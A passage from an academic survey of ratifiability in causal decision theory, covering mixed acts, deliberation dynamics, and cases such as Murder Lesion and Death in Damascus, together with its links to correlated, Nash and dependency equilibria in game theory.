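Harper recommends mixed acts for problems of this kind. Game theorists also need them to find equilibria in games such as matching pennies, and he thinks needing them is no more a defect in decision theory than in game theory. In Death in Damascus, the man should choose each city with probability one half, which is worth −50 if Death cannot foresee the outcome of the chance device.

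Harper also considers a version in which staying is worth 5 more wherever Death looks, because the man could visit his mother. An evidential theorist would now advise him to stay. Harper keeps the even mixture. This guarantees an expected value of −47.5, the most the man can guarantee if Death responds to each mixture by going wherever the man would do worse. But if Death matches the man's probabilities, as the demon did above, staying is better than an even mixture. U is equal for the two cities only if the man stays with probability 0.525. The right mixture depends on how the predictor responds to mixing, which descriptions of these problems often leave out.

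Another of Harper's examples, taken from the philosopher Reed Richter, suggests that a mixed act can do more than supply a ratifiable option where there was none. The agent and her partner each choose option 1 or option 2, and she expects her partner to do whatever she does. She gets 10 if they both choose option 1, 100 if they choose differently, and −1,000 if they both choose option 2. Richter thought that she should obviously choose option 1, although it is not ratifiable. Harper assumes that her partner will also copy any mixture she adopts, and finds that choosing option 1 with a probability of about 0.924 is ratifiable. This mixture has an expected value of 16.8, compared with 10 for option 1 alone, so even an evidential theorist should prefer it.

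Harper worked from examples, but Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proved that a ratifiable act always exists if there are finitely many simple acts and states, the agent can mix the acts in any proportions, and two further conditions hold. The first is that mixing carries no penalty, so in each state a mixed act gives the outcomes of the simple acts in the chosen proportions. The second is that if an agent does act A with probability p and act B otherwise, the probability of each state given the mixture is p times its probability given A, plus (1 − p) times its probability given B.

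The proof is close to Nash's proof that games have equilibria. Each mixture x has a set of best replies, which are the mixtures that would be best if the agent had the evidence that x provides. Under Halpern's two conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one mixture belongs to its own set of best replies. That mixture is ratifiable because it is best on the supposition that the agent adopts it.

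To show why he needs the second condition, Halpern imagines an agent who may choose either a red box or a blue box, and a predictor who puts $1,000 in the one he expects her not to choose. Choosing either box outright is not ratifiable, but tossing a fair coin to decide is. Now suppose that the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever he expects the agent to randomise. Choosing either box outright is still not ratifiable, and any mixture is now evidence that the money is in the red box, so choosing red outright would be better than mixing. No option is ratifiable, even though randomising does not itself reduce her payoff.

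The same question about evidence arises in Murder Lesion. Joyce supposes that using a chance device is no evidence about the lesion. The probability of the lesion given any mixture is then still 0.3, and shooting is still worth 4. A mixture that shoots with probability p is worth 4p, which is less than 4, so no mixture is ratifiable. If Halpern's second condition held, the probability of the lesion given the mixture would be 0.75p + 0.125(1 − p). This equals one half when p is 0.6, so a mixture that shoots 60% of the time would be ratifiable. Whether a mixed act helps depends on whether someone who leaves a killing to a chance device has shown the kind of nerve that the lesion produces. Joyce adds that people can usually ignore the device if they dislike the result.

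Harper calls a case "genuinely pathological" if no act is ratifiable even after the agent has considered randomising. He is content for causal decision theory to give no recommendation in such cases, but the agent still has to do something. Halpern doubts that all of these cases are so strange, since randomising takes mental effort and an agent might reasonably count that effort against it.

### Deliberating until beliefs settle

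Skyrms's model of deliberation suggests another response. As the man in Damascus begins to lean towards staying, he becomes more confident that he will stay, and so more confident that Death will look in Damascus. Going to Aleppo then has a higher U, so he starts to lean towards Aleppo. If he adjusts his beliefs in small enough steps, he settles at a probability of one half for each city, where U is equal for both and he has no reason to shift further. Harper suggests that such a man has become a chance device, because if he were forced to choose at that moment, he would carry out the even mixture without a coin.

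Joyce uses Skyrms's model to answer Egan. In his view, a causal theorist should evaluate acts by their current U but should not act on the evaluation until she has taken account of all her evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence about what she is likely to do. She should also be able to believe with high confidence that she will do what she evaluates as best. At the start of Murder Lesion she meets neither requirement. She prefers to shoot but thinks the probability that she will shoot is only 0.28. Once she notices her preference, she should expect to shoot, which is evidence that she has the lesion. Her beliefs settle only when she gives the lesion a probability of one half and U is 0 for both acts.

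Joyce describes two ways the agent might reach this point. In "free" updating, she holds fixed her probability for the lesion given each act and lets her inclination to shoot change. In "constrained" updating, she holds fixed the statistics about how often people with and without the lesion shoot, because she regards herself as a typical member of the population.

| | At the start | After free updating | After constrained updating |
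|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the lesion | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of shooting | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the lesion, given shooting | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Probability of the lesion, given refraining | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

At either end point Joyce would let her shoot or refrain, since U is the same for both. He therefore denies both that causal decision theory requires shooting and that refraining is the only rational choice. He thinks she should end up leaning towards refraining, but this depends on constrained updating. After free updating she leans towards shooting, and Joyce admits he has no principled argument against it.

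Deliberation doesn't make the acts ratifiable. After constrained updating, U(shoot | shoot) is 10 − (20 × 0.875) = −7.5 and U(shoot | refrain) is 10 − (20 × 0.25) = 5, so she will still regret either choice. Joyce accepts this and argues that when an agent would regret everything she could do, it makes no sense to forbid an act because she would regret it.

In *Back to ratificationism?*, Wolfgang Schwarz likes the general picture but questions the mechanism. He finds it unclear why discovering that an act has a higher U should make the agent slightly more confident that she will do it, or how much more confident she should become. He also considers a way to make the end point of deliberation something she can choose. In his example, a nearly perfect predictor has filled a black box and a white box, and the agent may open one.

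| | Predictor foresaw black | Predictor foresaw white |
|---|---|---|
| Open the black box | $2 | $1,000 |
| Open the white box | $1,000,000 | $1 |

Neither box is ratifiable. An evidential theorist advises opening the black box, to get $2 rather than $1. Schwarz finds this as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who reaches for the black box is almost certain that the white one holds $1 million. He thinks she should remain undecided. If a decision is a state of mind that leads to an act, indecision might be an option too, as a state that leads to different acts with different probabilities. If the predictor foresees these probabilities but not the resulting act, then in the only stable state she has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the black box. Each box then has an expected value of about $999.

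This solution fails if the predictor can foresee how indecision will end. In a later post, *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz imagines a Death who knows where the man will go even if the man doesn't. Then remaining undecided guarantees that they meet, which is worth −100. But the undecided man has no idea where Death is, so going to either city outright has a U of −50. Neither a decision nor indecision is stable. Schwarz then supposes that Death foresees decisions only 60% of the time but always foresees how indecision ends. Although neither city is ratifiable, the man should surely just choose one, since this gives him a 40% chance of survival instead of none.

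Frank Arntzenius's 2008 version of the deliberative approach doesn't treat indecision as a special state of mind. On his view, deliberation ends in a set of beliefs about what one will do. Schwarz thinks this leaves too much out, because he wants a decision theory to connect an agent's beliefs and desires with her behaviour as well as with her predictions about it. He doesn't know what to say about problems without an equilibrium, where every choice might be irrational, there might be no fact about which choices are rational, or the agent might need a separate rule.

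### Choosing among unratifiable acts

The simplest separate rule is to choose the act with the highest U on one's current beliefs. Skyrms attributes this policy to Rabinowicz and says that an agent who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well follow it, despite the regrets she expects. Halpern also thinks that the agent should follow causal decision theory and accept any regret. In the Mean Demon, an agent who followed the rule would choose act 1 if she gave state 1 a probability below 2/3. In Murder Lesion, an agent who followed it at the start would shoot, so Egan's objection applies in full.

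Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, describes a case in which changing the agent's beliefs would not help. A predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between boxes A and B. If he predicted that the agent would take one box, he put all the money in the other. She can also take an envelope containing $40, and if he predicted she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. She cannot randomise. Whatever she believes, U(A) and U(B) add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more and the envelope never has the highest U. But if she takes a box, she will almost certainly find it empty. Spencer is convinced that she has to take the envelope. That choice isn't ratifiable, because on the supposition that she takes the envelope, each box is worth $50.

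Another rule is to choose the act with the highest V when nothing is ratifiable. The agent would then take the envelope, refrain in Murder Lesion, and choose act 1 against the Mean Demon. This rule sometimes selects a dominated act, as in another of Spencer's cases. The agent points to one of two boxes with either hand and receives its contents, plus $5 if she uses her right hand. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. The predictor tries to put the money in the box she won't point to, but he can scan only the half of her brain that controls her right hand. His predictions are right 90% of the time if she points with her right hand and 50% of the time if she uses her left.

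Pointing with the right hand has a V of (0.1 × 100) + 5 = 15, and pointing with the left has a V of 50. Yet whichever box holds the money, pointing to a given box with the right hand pays $5 more than pointing to the same box with the left. No act is ratifiable. Spencer finds the left-handed acts reasonable and gives up the principle that an agent may never choose a dominated act. A causal theorist could answer that the case is just Newcomb's problem with a distraction added. Spencer agrees that an agent who could point only to the white box should use her right hand. On his view, therefore, removing some of an agent's options can make a permissible act impermissible.

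Several philosophers have tried to measure how badly an act fails the ratifiability test. David James Barnett argues for a graded notion of ratifiability, since one unratifiable act can still seem better than another. Spencer takes one such measure from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. To score an act A, the agent takes U(A | A) and subtracts the highest U that any act has on the supposition that she does A. A ratifiable act scores 0 and every other act has a negative score. The resulting rankings seem right for both the Frustrater and the Mean Demon. If the predictions are certain, the envelope scores 40 − 50 = −10 and each of the Frustrater's boxes scores 0 − 100 = −100. Against the Mean Demon, act 1 scores −50 and act 2 scores −100.

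In Murder Lesion, however, shooting scores −5 and refraining scores −7.5. An agent who refrains learns that she has probably missed an excellent opportunity, and on Joyce's figures this matters more than the expected harm of shooting. So the measure does not support Egan's verdict here, though it would if torture were bad enough. For example, if the agent valued torture at −20, shooting would score −12.5 and refraining −6.25.

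### Several ratifiable acts, or one bad one

When two acts are ratifiable, Harper's rule selects the one with the higher U on the agent's current beliefs, while other ratificationists choose the one with the higher V. In the Nice Demon, if the agent starts out expecting to choose act 1, Harper's rule selects act 1 and the V rule selects act 2.

The two rules also disagree about the popcorn problem, where the man stays in his seat under Harper's rule and goes to the lobby under the rival rule. Anyone who agrees with Sobel that he should stay has a reason to prefer Harper's rule. In favor of the rival rule, Schwarz argues that agents who go straight to the best equilibrium generally do better than agents who let their beliefs drift to the nearest one. He concedes, though, that an agent who goes straight to the best equilibrium changes her beliefs without evidence.

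The only ratifiable act can also be a poor choice. In a problem Skyrms devised, a very good predictor has put money under three shells, and the agent may choose one. Harper gives these payoffs in dollars.

| | Foresaw shell 1 | Foresaw shell 2 | Foresaw shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose shell 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose shell 2 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Choose shell 3 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

Shell 1 is ratifiable because an agent who chooses it can expect nothing under the others. Shells 2 and 3 are not, since choosing either is evidence that the other holds more. An agent who insists on a ratifiable simple act has to take ten cents when she could be nearly sure of at least ten dollars.

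Harper again recommends mixing. If the agent chooses shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and the predictor foresees the mixture but not the result, each of the two shells is worth about $73. The mixture is ratifiable too, and it has a higher U than shell 1 unless she is extremely confident that the predictor foresaw shell 1. This works only if she can randomise and the mixture provides the right kind of evidence. Spencer uses a version in which the agent chooses one shell outright, the ratifiable shell pays $5 and the others pay about $9 if the prediction is right. He concludes that ratifiability alone doesn't make an act better than its rivals. The graded measure he takes from Gallow doesn't help either, because the ratifiable shell scores 0 and the others score −1.

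Skyrms describes a similar difficulty in a two-player game. Each player has three acts, and the only Nash equilibrium without mixing is for both to choose the middle one. But each player's other two acts both *weakly dominate* the middle one, meaning that each is never worse than it and sometimes better. The following payoffs, with the row player's first, have this structure.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
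|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Centre | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A player who expects the other to choose the middle act gets 0 whatever she does, so her own middle act is ratifiable. In each of the four corners, one player would gain by switching to the opposite side. Skyrms says that if the players know enough about each other's reasoning and cannot mix, the middle acts are the only ratifiable ones. But both players would be better off in any corner, and neither risks anything by giving up the middle act.

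Schwarz constructs a case in which mixing does not help. The god Dionysos predicts where the agent will go, even if she is undecided and goes there by chance. If he foresees Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet her there and subject her to a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he foresees Homs, he will release a lethal gas in Aleppo and Damascus. If she goes to Homs, another god will torture her there, whatever Dionysos predicted.

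| | Foresaw Aleppo | Foresaw Damascus | Foresaw Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable city, and indecision between the other two is unstable because Dionysos can foresee how it will end. Going to Homs to avoid a loss of 1 seems crazy, but Schwarz notes that an agent could defend it the way causal theorists defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She would say that Dionysos has foreseen that she will go to Homs, the gas is ready, and torture is now better than death. She may wish he had thought her irrational, but she cannot change his prediction.

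Schwarz also considers letting the agent evaluate groups of acts. If she goes to Aleppo or Damascus with equal probability, the two cities have an average U of −0.5 and Homs has a U of −10. The pair is therefore ratifiable, although neither city is ratifiable alone, and she could choose the pair first and then pick either city. A commenter on the post reaches the same answer by comparing how much better off each choice would leave her. If she goes to Aleppo, she can expect to be 9 units better off than in Homs, but if she goes to Homs, she can expect to be only 5 units better off than elsewhere. If the gas were worth −30, the 5 would become 10, and the commenter would choose Homs. This calculation compares Aleppo and Damascus with Homs but not with each other. If it compared each city with its best alternative, Homs would be the choice even with the original payoffs.

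### Is ratifiability a requirement?

Joyce separates two principles that a defender of ratifiability might hold. The stronger one forbids any act that the agent knows she would regret as soon as she had chosen it. It would forbid every act in Murder Lesion, and Joyce rejects it. The weaker one forbids such an act only if she has an alternative that she would not regret. It forbids nothing in Murder Lesion, but in the shell case it requires her to take the ten-cent shell if she cannot mix.

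Ratifiability might instead be used to break ties between acts that have the same U. But such ties are rare except at the end of the kind of deliberation Joyce describes, and the tied acts may then all be unratifiable. In Murder Lesion, neither shooting nor refraining is ratifiable, so this tie-breaker would favour neither.

Egan argued that no version of ratificationism would avoid his objections, and supported this with a three-option case. Johan Gustafsson replied in 2011 with a new version designed to give the intuitive answers, including in that case. Such a reply can at most show that a ratifiability rule fits people's judgements about the cases. A more recent argument supports the rule without relying on those judgements.

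*The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2023) starts from the idea that an agent should never refuse free evidence before making a decision. This follows from Savage's theory if looking at the evidence is not itself a sign of anything. If looking is a sign of something, an agent who maximises U may have to refuse the evidence. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz argues that an agent who accepts only ratifiable acts never has to refuse it.

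In his example, the agent can bet that a coin in a black box is lying heads up. She values winning at 1, losing at −2 and not betting at 0. She may first look at a coin in a white box without penalty. A psychologist tried to predict whether she will look, and he left the black-box coin heads up if he thought she would. The probability of heads in the black box is 0.6 given that she looks and 0.5 given that she doesn't. If she looks, she is equally likely to see heads or tails in the white box. Seeing heads would raise her probability for heads in the black box to 0.8, so a bet would be worth 0.4 and she would make it. Seeing tails would lower it to 0.4, and she would not bet.

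Looking is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on the supposition that she looks. If she didn't look, she would not bet and would get 0, so looking is ratifiable. Suppose instead that she doesn't look. The black-box coin then has an even chance of being heads. Looking would have led her to bet with probability 2/3 if the coin is heads and 1/4 if it is tails, so it would have been worth (0.5 × 2/3 × 1) + (0.5 × 1/4 × −2), or about 0.083. This is more than 0, so not looking is unratifiable.

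If we change the example slightly, maximising U can lead an agent to refuse free evidence. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.4 given that she doesn't look, and she is almost certain that she won't. By her present beliefs, looking is worth about (0.4 × 2/3 × 1) + (0.6 × 1/4 × −2), or −0.03. She expects that if she looked, she would treat her looking as a sign of heads and then make bets that she now thinks unwise. Not looking has the higher U. Both acts are ratifiable here, so the ratifiability rule allows her to look but does not require it.

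Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's proof depends on seven assumptions, including that the later bet is not itself evidence about the coin. Two of the others are that looking changes the probabilities of the states from their initial values and that not looking leaves them unchanged. If looking and not looking are the agent's only options and she gives each some probability, the initial values are an average of the probabilities conditional on looking and those conditional on not looking, so the two assumptions cannot both be true. The main result does not need the second one. Once the agent supposes that she looks, the evidence is ordinary free evidence, and Savage's reasoning applies to the probabilities she has on that supposition.

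Dziurosz-Serafinowicz admits that the strict rule creates dilemmas elsewhere. In another of Egan's cases, the agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them and is confident that she isn't one, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Neither pressing nor refraining is ratifiable, so the rule forbids both, although refraining seems clearly better.

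Spencer instead uses ratifiability to select the quantity an agent should maximise, because he thinks no single quantity determines what is rational in every problem. He scores a quantity by how much actual value the agent expects from the acts that maximise it. For any quantity that depends only on her beliefs and desires, this score is the average U of those acts, so no such quantity can score higher than U. But she can be guided by U only if some act has the highest U both on her current beliefs and on the supposition that she does it. Otherwise, she would lose her reason for choosing the act by choosing it. If no act meets this condition for U, she has to use the best-scoring quantity for which some act meets the same condition.

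On this view, a ratifiable act must still have the highest U before the agent chooses it. If she is confident that she will choose the poor shell, she should choose it, because she then has good reason to think the others are empty. Otherwise she should not choose it. Two people with the same preferences could face the same three shells, and one would have to take the poor shell simply because she already expected to.

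## How is ratifiability related to equilibrium in games?

A best reply is an act that does at least as well as any alternative, given the agent's beliefs about what she does not control. An act is ratifiable if it is a best reply to the beliefs she would have on the supposition that she chose it. Strategies are in Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the others. In a game, the ratifiability test applies to each player's act, and the other players' acts are the states. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, Ann wins if the coins match, and she is certain Bob will foresee what she shows. On the supposition that she shows heads, she expects Bob to show tails, so tails would be better for her. Tails fails the test in the same way, so neither act is ratifiable. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium for the same reason, since one player would always do better by switching.

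Skyrms shows that if players know enough about their own rationality, they must expect to choose ratifiable acts, and the main equilibrium concepts of game theory then follow. He starts with a result about a single agent, which he calls the ratifiability lemma.

### What an agent can predict about her own choice

Suppose an agent is about to learn one of finitely many things, perhaps by running an experiment or just by thinking. She knows that she will update on what she learns and then choose an act with the highest U. She also knows which act she will choose after each possible result, including how she will break ties. According to the lemma, she is already certain that she will choose an act that is ratifiable by her present beliefs.

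To illustrate this with the umbrella problem, suppose the agent hears one of three equally likely forecasts before she leaves. She takes the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 1/11.

| Forecast | Chance of rain | What she will do |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.65 | Take the umbrella |
| Changeable | 0.20 | Take the umbrella |
| Fine | 0.05 | Leave it |

Before the forecast, her probability of rain is 0.3. Taking the umbrella is now evidence of rain, because she will act on the forecast. If she supposes that she takes it, she can infer that the forecast was wet or changeable, so her probability of rain rises to 0.425. Then U(take | take) = −0.575 and U(leave | take) = −4.25, so taking it is ratifiable. If she supposes that she leaves it, the forecast must have been fine. Then U(leave | leave) = −0.5 and U(take | leave) = −0.95, so leaving it is also ratifiable.

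The proof generalises this reasoning. Since the agent knows what she will do after each result, supposing that she does A amounts to supposing that she got one of the results that lead to A. After each of those results, A has the highest U. Given that she got one of them, the U of any act is a weighted average of its U after each of those results, with the same weights for every act. A therefore has the highest U given that she does A, which makes it ratifiable. An unratifiable act can't be her choice after any result, so she must give it probability zero.

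The assumption about ties is necessary. If the agent doesn't know how she will break a tie, she might learn something from her final choice that she didn't learn from the result, such as what a predictor foresaw. Supposing that she does A would then no longer be equivalent to supposing a certain set of results. This is why an agent facing the Mean Demon can be sure of maximising U although neither act is ratifiable.

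In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act, so the lemma implies that an agent who satisfies its conditions is certain from the start that she will take both. Skyrms assumes that she is also certain the predictor is right, so she is certain that the opaque box is empty. V(two boxes) is therefore 1,000, but V(one box) is undefined because she gives taking one box a probability of zero. As a result, she cannot find that V and U recommend different acts.

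This does not refute the evidential theorist, because the lemma assumes that the agent knows she will maximise U. An agent who knew that she would maximise V could be equally certain of taking one box, and she would then have no defined value for taking two. The lemma adds an explanation to Jeffrey's idea. A causal decision maker who knows herself well enough never has to reject one-boxing at the end of her deliberation, because she gave it zero probability at the beginning.

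### Correlated equilibrium

The game theorist Robert Aumann had used the same kind of reasoning for several players in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), where he wanted to explain why rational players should be in equilibrium at all. In a Nash equilibrium, Ann and Bob each do their part only if they expect the other to do so too. Aumann thought many people would find this "a plain old circular argument: consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

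In Aumann's model, each player begins with probabilities for every way the world might be, including what each player does. Each then receives some private information, updates on it and chooses an act with the highest U. It is common knowledge that they all do this: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann proved that if the players also begin with the same probabilities, their acts form a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of acts such that, if a referee drew a combination from it and told each player only her own part, nobody could expect to gain by disobeying while the others obeyed.

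Skyrms points out that Aumann's argument relies on ratifiability, although Aumann did not know the philosophical literature and did not isolate the concept. By the lemma, each player is sure to choose a ratifiable act. If someone privately told her in advance which act that would be, she would have no reason to deviate. Stronger assumptions about the players' beliefs give stronger kinds of equilibrium.

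| What holds of the players | Resulting equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Each is sure that she will maximise U and knows how she will break ties | Subjective correlated equilibrium, in which players may have different probabilities |
| They also begin with the same probabilities | Correlated equilibrium |
| They also know in advance what everyone will do | Nash equilibrium |

In the game of Chicken, acts can be ratifiable without forming a Nash equilibrium. Ann and Bob drive towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Aumann gives these payoffs, with Ann's first.

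| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a referee has three cards. One has both drivers swerve, one has only Ann swerve, and one has only Bob swerve. He draws a card at random and tells each driver only what she or he should do. If he tells Ann to swerve, Bob is equally likely to swerve or drive on:

U(swerve | swerve) = (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × 2) = 4

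U(drive on | swerve) = (0.5 × 7) + (0.5 × 0) = 3.5

If he tells her to drive on, she knows that Bob will swerve, so U(drive on | drive on) is 7 and U(swerve | drive on) is 6. Both of Ann's acts are ratifiable, and since the game is symmetrical, so are both of Bob's.

Each driver can expect 5 from this arrangement. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and gets 2 while the other drives on and gets 7. In the third, each swerves with probability 2/3, independently of the other, and expects about 4.67. No lottery over these equilibria could give both drivers 5, since the two drivers' payoffs add up to at most about 9.33 in any of them. The referee has to keep each instruction private. If both drivers knew that the card told both to swerve, each would rather drive on and get 7.

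Before the referee speaks, V(drive on) is 7 and V(swerve) is 4, so Ann should hope to learn that she is going to drive on. But if he tells her to swerve and she drives on anyway, she can expect only 3.5. The instruction already provides all the evidence about Bob that her act could, much as the felt desire to smoke does in the tickle defence. Aumann gives a similar explanation of why his players may condition on their own choices. A player is conditioning on the information that led her to her choice, and the choice itself doesn't help her guess what the others will do.

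Ordinary differences in what the players know can have the same effect as a referee or a coin. Aumann says that in matching pennies, each player may know exactly what she will do while the other considers heads and tails equally likely. The probabilities then describe the other player's ignorance, and nobody has to randomise. Players' actions can also be correlated without collusion. If two players went to the same business school and a third does not know what it teaches, the third may expect them to act alike without being able to guess what they will do.

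The assumption of shared starting probabilities is harder to defend. Aumann argues that people may disagree because they have different information, but that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He also shows how little remains if he drops the assumption, using a game in which the column player loses whatever the row player gains. The row player's gains are:

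| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Two rational players should surely choose top and left, which pays the row player 1. But suppose they avoid top and left, and each believes that she will win two out of three plays in the four remaining cells. Each then expects to gain (2/3 × 9) − (1/3 × 9) = 3 and would get only 2 by switching to her safe option. Both of each player's remaining acts are ratifiable, so this is a subjective correlated equilibrium, although the two players can't both gain 3 from each other. Ratifiability alone ensures that each player's choice fits her own beliefs, but it doesn't make the players' beliefs consistent with each other. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, notes that Aumann's claim about rationality depends on the controversial common prior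 assumption.

### What would the other player have done?

To compare swerving with driving on, Ann needs to decide what would stay the same if she made the other choice. Shin gives two versions of the ratifiability test. In one, Ann supposes that she fails to carry out her decision, as Jeffrey proposed. In the other, she relies on her beliefs about what would be true if she acted differently.

Shin built a theory of equilibrium on such beliefs in *Counterfactuals and a theory of equilibrium in games* (1992). In Jeffrey's framework, an act is a set of possible states of the world, and choosing the act ensures that the true state is in that set. The framework doesn't determine which state would have been true if the agent had chosen another act. Suppose that Ann and Bob both swerve in Chicken. Whether swerving was Ann's best reply depends on what Bob would have done if she had driven on. If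 he would still have swerved, she would have got 7, so swerving was not her best reply. If he would have driven on too, she would have got 0, so it was. Skyrms and Aumann hold Bob's act fixed. Jeffrey's version gives the same answer except in cases like van Fraassen's clone.

An agent who maximises V treats the other player's act as varying with her own. Skyrms credits Bernard Walliser with pointing out in 1988 that this is connected to Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses a move expecting a follower to see it and make a best reply. Harper's game with acts A1 and A2 shows the resemblance once the other player's payoffs are included.

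| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| A2 | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

The follower prefers B1 if the leader plays A1, and B2 if the leader plays A2. The leader therefore gets 3 from A1 and 2 from A2, and should play A1. V(A1) and V(A2) are also 3 and 2 for a player who moves at the same time as her opponent but is certain that he will choose the best reply to her act. If she maximises V, she plays A1 too, as if her opponent could see her move.

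If the leader really moves first, the other player's reply is a consequence of her act, so a causal theorist would also advise A1. If they move at the same time, his act is a state that hers cannot affect, and A2 is better for her whatever he does. The only Nash equilibrium is then A2 and B2, which gives her 2. If she plays A1 because she thinks of herself as a leader, but he expects her to play her equilibrium strategy, he will play B2 and she will get nothing. An evidential theorist can answer that she has assumed his act will match hers, and that if she is right she gets 3 rather than 2.

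Expecting a best reply doesn't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Confessing is the best reply to either act, so a prisoner who expects a best reply from her partner expects him to confess whatever she does. As Harper notes, confessing then has both higher V and higher U for her. Silence has higher V only if she expects her partner to be like her, rather than to respond optimally to her.

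### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed dependency equilibrium in 2003 for players whose acts are correlated in this way. *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) explains that he wanted to rationalise cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of acts in which every act with positive probability has the highest V for the player who might choose it.

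Suppose both prisoners are certain to stay silent. Then V(silent) is −1, but V(confess) is undefined because confessing has probability zero. Spohn avoids this problem by using a sequence of distributions that approach certainty. For example, let both prisoners confess with a small probability and otherwise both stay silent. However small that probability is, V(confess) is −5 and V(silent) is −1. As the probability shrinks to zero, the distributions approach certain silence, so mutual silence is a dependency equilibrium. Portakal and Windisch propose two alternative definitions to handle such boundary cases.

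Mutual confession is a dependency equilibrium too. If the prisoners' acts are independent, conditional probabilities equal unconditional ones, so V equals U and confessing is best. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves that in games with two players and two acts each, every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium in Spohn's sense.

Correlated equilibrium also allows dependence between the players' acts but treats that dependence differently. In Chicken, the three-card arrangement is a correlated equilibrium but not a dependency equilibrium, because Ann sometimes swerves although V(swerve) is 4 and V(drive on) is 7. Both drivers swerving for certain can be a dependency equilibrium, because if each would take their own driving on as a sign that the other was driving on too, V(swerve) is 6 and V(drive on) is 0. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who is sure the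 other will swerve does better to drive on.

Dependency equilibria are common. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) generalises a theorem of Spohn's and shows, in a model of players with private information, that if an outcome improves on a Nash-type equilibrium and leaves no player worse off, it is a dependency equilibrium. The concept therefore permits cooperation in many games, but it doesn't explain why players should believe in the correlation that supports it. Portakal and Windisch describe the players' acts as influencing each other in a causal loop. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) refers instead to a history that the players know and can use to anticipate one another.

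A causal theorist would treat these explanations differently. If the acts influence each other, the other player's act is no longer a state, and U can account for the influence. If the players only share a history, each can gain by deviating while the other's act stays the same. The defender of dependency equilibria has to say, as the one-boxer does, that the correlation should guide choice even when neither act influences the other.

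Real groups may lie in between, with some players acting together and others independently. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* describes equilibria for these cases, using a graph to specify which players' acts depend on each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning by several agents at once, finds that every dependency equilibrium can be expressed as another kind of correlated equilibrium, in which the agents also receive signals from a shared device.

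### How much self-knowledge does equilibrium require?

One might object that these results get equilibrium from self-knowledge rather than from rationality, and Skyrms agrees that the assumptions are powerful. An agent can maximise U without knowing that she will, and her initial probabilities then need only be coherent. The lemma restricts them further only when she knows what she will do with each piece of information.

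Death in Damascus shows how restrictive Aumann's assumptions can be. Suppose they hold for both the man and Death, treated as a player who wants to meet him. The game is zero-sum, and in its only correlated equilibrium each player is equally likely to go to either city, independently of the other, so Death finds the man half the time. If the man instead believes that Death predicts him with 99% accuracy, at least one of the assumptions must be false. The existence of equilibria in games therefore doesn't guarantee a ratifiable act for someone who faces a predictor.

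The lemma also doesn't cover Joyce's treatment of Murder Lesion, because the agent's deliberation ends in a tie and she doesn't know how she will break it. If she knew, her beliefs about the lesion would change and the tie would disappear.

To those who find equilibrium too demanding, Aumann replies that correlated equilibrium requires less than Nash equilibrium. When players use mixed acts in a Nash equilibrium, they behave as if each knew exactly what the others believe about her. Correlated equilibrium doesn't require this. In the three-card version of Chicken, if Ann is told to drive on, she is certain that Bob will swerve, and if she is told to swerve, she thinks there is an even chance that he will. When Bob is told to swerve, he can't tell which of these beliefs she has. Aumann also argues that including the players' choices in the description of the world does not take away their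 freedom, because the description is for an outside observer who doesn't know what they will want to do.

Even so, his players must be rational in every state the model allows, and each must know how she will respond to whatever she learns. Someone who knows this much about herself has little left to deliberate about except the facts. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, uses Aumann's model to argue that rationality in games does not necessarily lead to correlated equilibrium. The objection succeeds against the claim that rational players must be in equilibrium, but it does not affect the lemma, which applies only to agents who have this self-knowledge.

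### Decisions that produce their own evidence

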